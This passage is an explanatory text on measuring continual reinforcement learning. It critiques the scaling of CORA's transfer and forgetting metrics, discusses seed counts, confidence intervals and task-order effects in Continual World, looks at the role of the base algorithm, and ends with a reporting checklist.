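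**CORA's substitute.** In full, the zero-shot transfer score that Powers and colleagues use instead is

Z = 10 × (score after earlier tasks − score of the untrained network) / |highest score in the run|.

The unprotected baseline's zero-shot transfer averages 4.3 on the MiniHack dungeon games, where several early tasks are much alike, and 0.8 on the more varied Procgen games. Zero-shot transfer doesn't measure faster learning. That would matter in Continual World, where each new task starts with an untrained output layer, so zero-shot transfer would be close to zero whatever the rest of the network had learned. Yet fine-tuning's forward transfer, which does measure faster learning, was 0.77 the first time it learned to unplug a peg.

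Dividing by the highest score in the same run also puts each agent's result on a different scale. Suppose two agents both score 10 on a new game before training on it, and their untrained networks scored 0. If one later reaches 100 and the other 20, their zero-shot transfer is 1 and 5, so the agent that learned less gets the higher transfer score even though both started training on the game at 10.

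CORA's forgetting score has the same divisor. An agent whose return falls from 100 to 50 scores 5, while one that reaches 2 by luck and drops back to 0 scores 10. On a sequence of household tasks in which the object changes, CLEAR's forgetting was 5.6 and EWC's was 0.1, although CLEAR had the highest returns across the household sequences. Powers and colleagues warn that their transfer and forgetting measures are less meaningful when returns are low. Dividing by a fixed number for each task, the same for every agent, would avoid the problem.

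**Single-task experts.** *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) defines measures that compare a learner with an expert trained on only one task. *Relative performance* measures whether the learner matches the expert, and *sample efficiency* measures whether it makes better use of its experience than the expert does. *L2Explorer* (2022), which introduces an environment for testing lifelong reinforcement learning, uses the same measures. When a task returns several times, the evaluator joins the learner's training periods on that task into one curve and compares it with the expert's curve over the same amount of experience.

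The choice of expert can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose each imaginary agent visits a task three times for 20,000 steps, with other tasks in between, and relative performance is the agent's average score divided by the expert's. The quick agent relearns the task on every visit and averages 0.50, but it would average 0.83 without interruptions. The retentive agent averages 0.24 either way. If each agent's expert is its own uninterrupted version, the quick agent's relative performance is 0.60 and the retentive agent's is 1.00. If the uninterrupted quick agent is the expert for both, the values are 0.60 and 0.29. The first comparison measures how much interruptions reduce each agent's performance, while using a common expert shows which agent performs better.

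### Why one long run is one sample

Wołczyk and colleagues typically repeated each Continual World run with 20 seeds, but used 10 in their 2022 experiments. Powers and colleagues used five seeds for most of CORA and three for the household tasks. Liu and colleagues used seven.

More steps can't make up for too few runs. An agent that happens to find a good way to grip the hammer gets better experience to learn from, so its later scores all share that early luck. Suppose the true success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10 but stays constant within each run, and each probe of ten attempts adds noise of 0.16. If the experimenter averages m probes from each of n runs, the standard error of the mean is

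√[(0.10² + 0.16²/m) / n].

One probe from one run gives a standard error of 0.19. A thousand probes from the same run reduce it only to 0.10, while one probe from each of 20 runs gives 0.04.

Meinert and colleagues therefore recommend treating each seed as a separate life with a new agent. If an agent carried what it had learned from one seed's world to the next, that would be a different test, because it would face a sequence of worlds with a reset between them.

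**Intervals.** A common approximate 95% confidence interval, which appears in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026), is the mean ± 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across n runs. With few runs this is too narrow, because s is itself a poor estimate. Student's t distribution allows for that. With s = 0.10, the half-widths are:

| Runs | Normal approximation | Student's t |
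|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Intervals can still miss the true mean when scores have an unusual distribution. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several kinds of interval for ten runs of DQN in a small test environment. Four of them missed the true mean, estimated from 250 runs. An interval that made few assumptions included it, but such intervals tend to be extremely wide even with many runs.

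The number of seeds also affects how often an experiment misses a real difference. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number with this in mind. If two agents' true mean scores differ by 0.10 and each agent's score has a standard deviation of 0.10 across runs, a t-test at the 5% level detects the difference only about 29% of the time with five runs per agent, and about 87% of the time with 20.

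*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends reporting intervals and the size of the improvement instead of labeling results significant or not significant. It also recommends calculating an interval for the difference when two agents' intervals overlap. Suppose one agent scores 0.60 ± 0.06 and another scores 0.70 ± 0.06. Their intervals overlap, but if the runs are independent, the difference is 0.10 ± 0.08, an interval that excludes zero.

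**Which average to report.** Experiments in the same paper repeatedly drew groups of runs from a pool of 100. Median scores remained substantially uncertain even with 50 runs. The *interquartile mean*, which averages only the middle half of the scores, had much narrower confidence intervals. But in a continual test, the scores it leaves out may matter most. If 16 of 20 runs score 0.90 and four collapse to 0, the mean is 0.72 and the interquartile mean is 0.90. Someone with a single robot would want to know about the one-in-five chance of collapse. The standard deviation and the individual scores show this risk better than a confidence interval, which describes only the uncertainty in the average.

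### The order of the tasks

Ten tasks have about 3.6 million possible orders, and many experiments use one. Powers and colleagues kept the order from earlier work or the order in which the games' creators listed them. Besides the two shuffled orders of Continual World that hurt EWC, Wołczyk and colleagues tested 20 random ones. These are the final scores for the ten-task sequence:

| Method | Usual order | Average of 20 random orders |
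|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| EWC | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| MAS | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| VCL | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| L2 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.29 | 0.27 |

PackNet and EWC keep their ranks, but MAS's lead of 0.11 over L2 disappears. PackNet's forward transfer also falls from 0.21 to −0.04, so its good transfer in the usual order may not carry over to other orders.

Experimenters can draw a new task order for every seed without adding any runs. The interval then covers variation in the order as well as in the seed. Giving every method the same orders also makes comparisons more precise, because the experimenter can subtract one method's score from another's on each order. A fixed order is still useful for studying a particular switch, such as from hammering to pushing.

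An interval computed from repeated runs reflects only what varied among those runs. Wołczyk and colleagues report PackNet's transfer with tasks in the usual order twice, as 0.21 (90% interval 0.16 to 0.25) and as 0.38 (0.36 to 0.41). Different seeds are unlikely to explain this gap, so some setting probably differed between the two experiments.

### The algorithm underneath

EWC and PackNet don't learn tasks by themselves. They modify a base algorithm, which is SAC in Continual World and IMPALA in CORA. In 2022, Wołczyk and colleagues changed only how SAC explores during the first 10,000 steps of each task. Instead of moving at random, the agent explored with its most successful old policy, as ClonEx-SAC does. The results are for the twenty-task sequence:

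| Method | Exploration | Final performance | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Random | 0.60 | −0.14 |
| EWC | Best old policy | 0.71 | +0.28 |
| PackNet | Random | 0.80 | +0.18 |
| PackNet | Best old policy | 0.82 | +0.23 |

PackNet transfers far better than EWC with random exploration but slightly worse with the other exploration rule, which also shrinks PackNet's lead in final performance from 0.20 to 0.11. The slowdown in new learning earlier attributed to EWC was therefore partly due to SAC's exploration. The estimate of how much transfer a good agent could achieve also rose, from 0.46 to 0.55.

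Wołczyk and colleagues then looked for the source of the transfer. For all 100 ordered pairs of tasks, including each task followed by itself, they carried over one part of SAC from the first task to the second and started the others afresh. Keeping the critic, which predicts future reward, gave an average forward transfer of 0.20. Keeping the policy network gave 0.06, and exploring with the old policy gave 0.09. All three together gave 0.35, the sum of the separate effects. A base algorithm without this kind of critic might transfer much less, or differently. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions might not hold with another algorithm.

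The base algorithm's settings can also favour one method. Continual World chose SAC's learning rate and batch size by how well the fine-tuning baseline learned each task, then used them for most of the other methods. An agent that has to protect old skills might do better with a lower learning rate.

In Continual Bench, the base algorithm mattered more than the choice of method for reducing forgetting. Replacing SAC with a planner raised Coreset's final performance by about 25 points, though part of that gain may come from the planner's use of the reward function. The four methods that Liu and colleagues combined with SAC differed by only about ten points.

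Even with the same base algorithm, the ranking of methods can change from one benchmark to another. With SAC, Perfect Memory does as well as PackNet in Continual Bench but far worse in Continual World. With IMPALA, EWC cuts the forgetting score from 5.6 to 0.7 on Atari games, but on Procgen games its score is 2.5, compared with 2.2 for the unprotected baseline.

Network size raises the same question. Kumar et al. found that keeping old knowledge stopped helping once the network became small enough, and PackNet has fewer weights to divide among tasks in a small network. Ideally, an experimenter would test each method with at least two base algorithms and two network sizes, and compare it with fine-tuning under the same algorithm and size. For all eight Continual World methods, that would take 640 runs of 100 hours. Testing only PackNet, EWC and fine-tuning on the ten-task sequence, where results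 are mostly similar to those on the longer sequence, would take 240 runs of about 50 hours. The total would be about 12,000 hours, compared with 16,000 for the original comparison.

### What to report

If the complete curves are available, a reader with a smaller budget can reuse published runs by cutting each curve short and recalculating the scores. This doesn't work for an agent that planned for the full length. After ten tasks of a twenty-task run, PackNet has used only half of its network, whereas in a ten-task run it could have used all of it. The designer of such an agent has to repeat the experiment, and needs a detailed enough description to do so. Meinert and colleagues also want researchers to report the resources used to develop an agent separately from how efficiently it learns in the scored run.

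A report should state or include:

- the labels, boundary signals, reward functions and resets each agent gets in training and in tests, and whether it knows the number of tasks or the length of the run;
- the task orders, the lengths of phases and episodes, and the schedule of probes;
- the training rewards and probe scores from every run, over time and before any rescaling;
- the reference agent's algorithm, settings, number of runs and unscaled scores;
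- the number of runs, what changed between them, their standard deviation and the method for calculating intervals;
- the base algorithm, the network size, and the results of fine-tuning with both;
- the updates, computation, memory and clock time each agent used, with the hardware;
- all earlier training, simulator use and tuning trials, and whether the agent's weights or memory changed during the scored run;
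- the code, with the settings for every agent.
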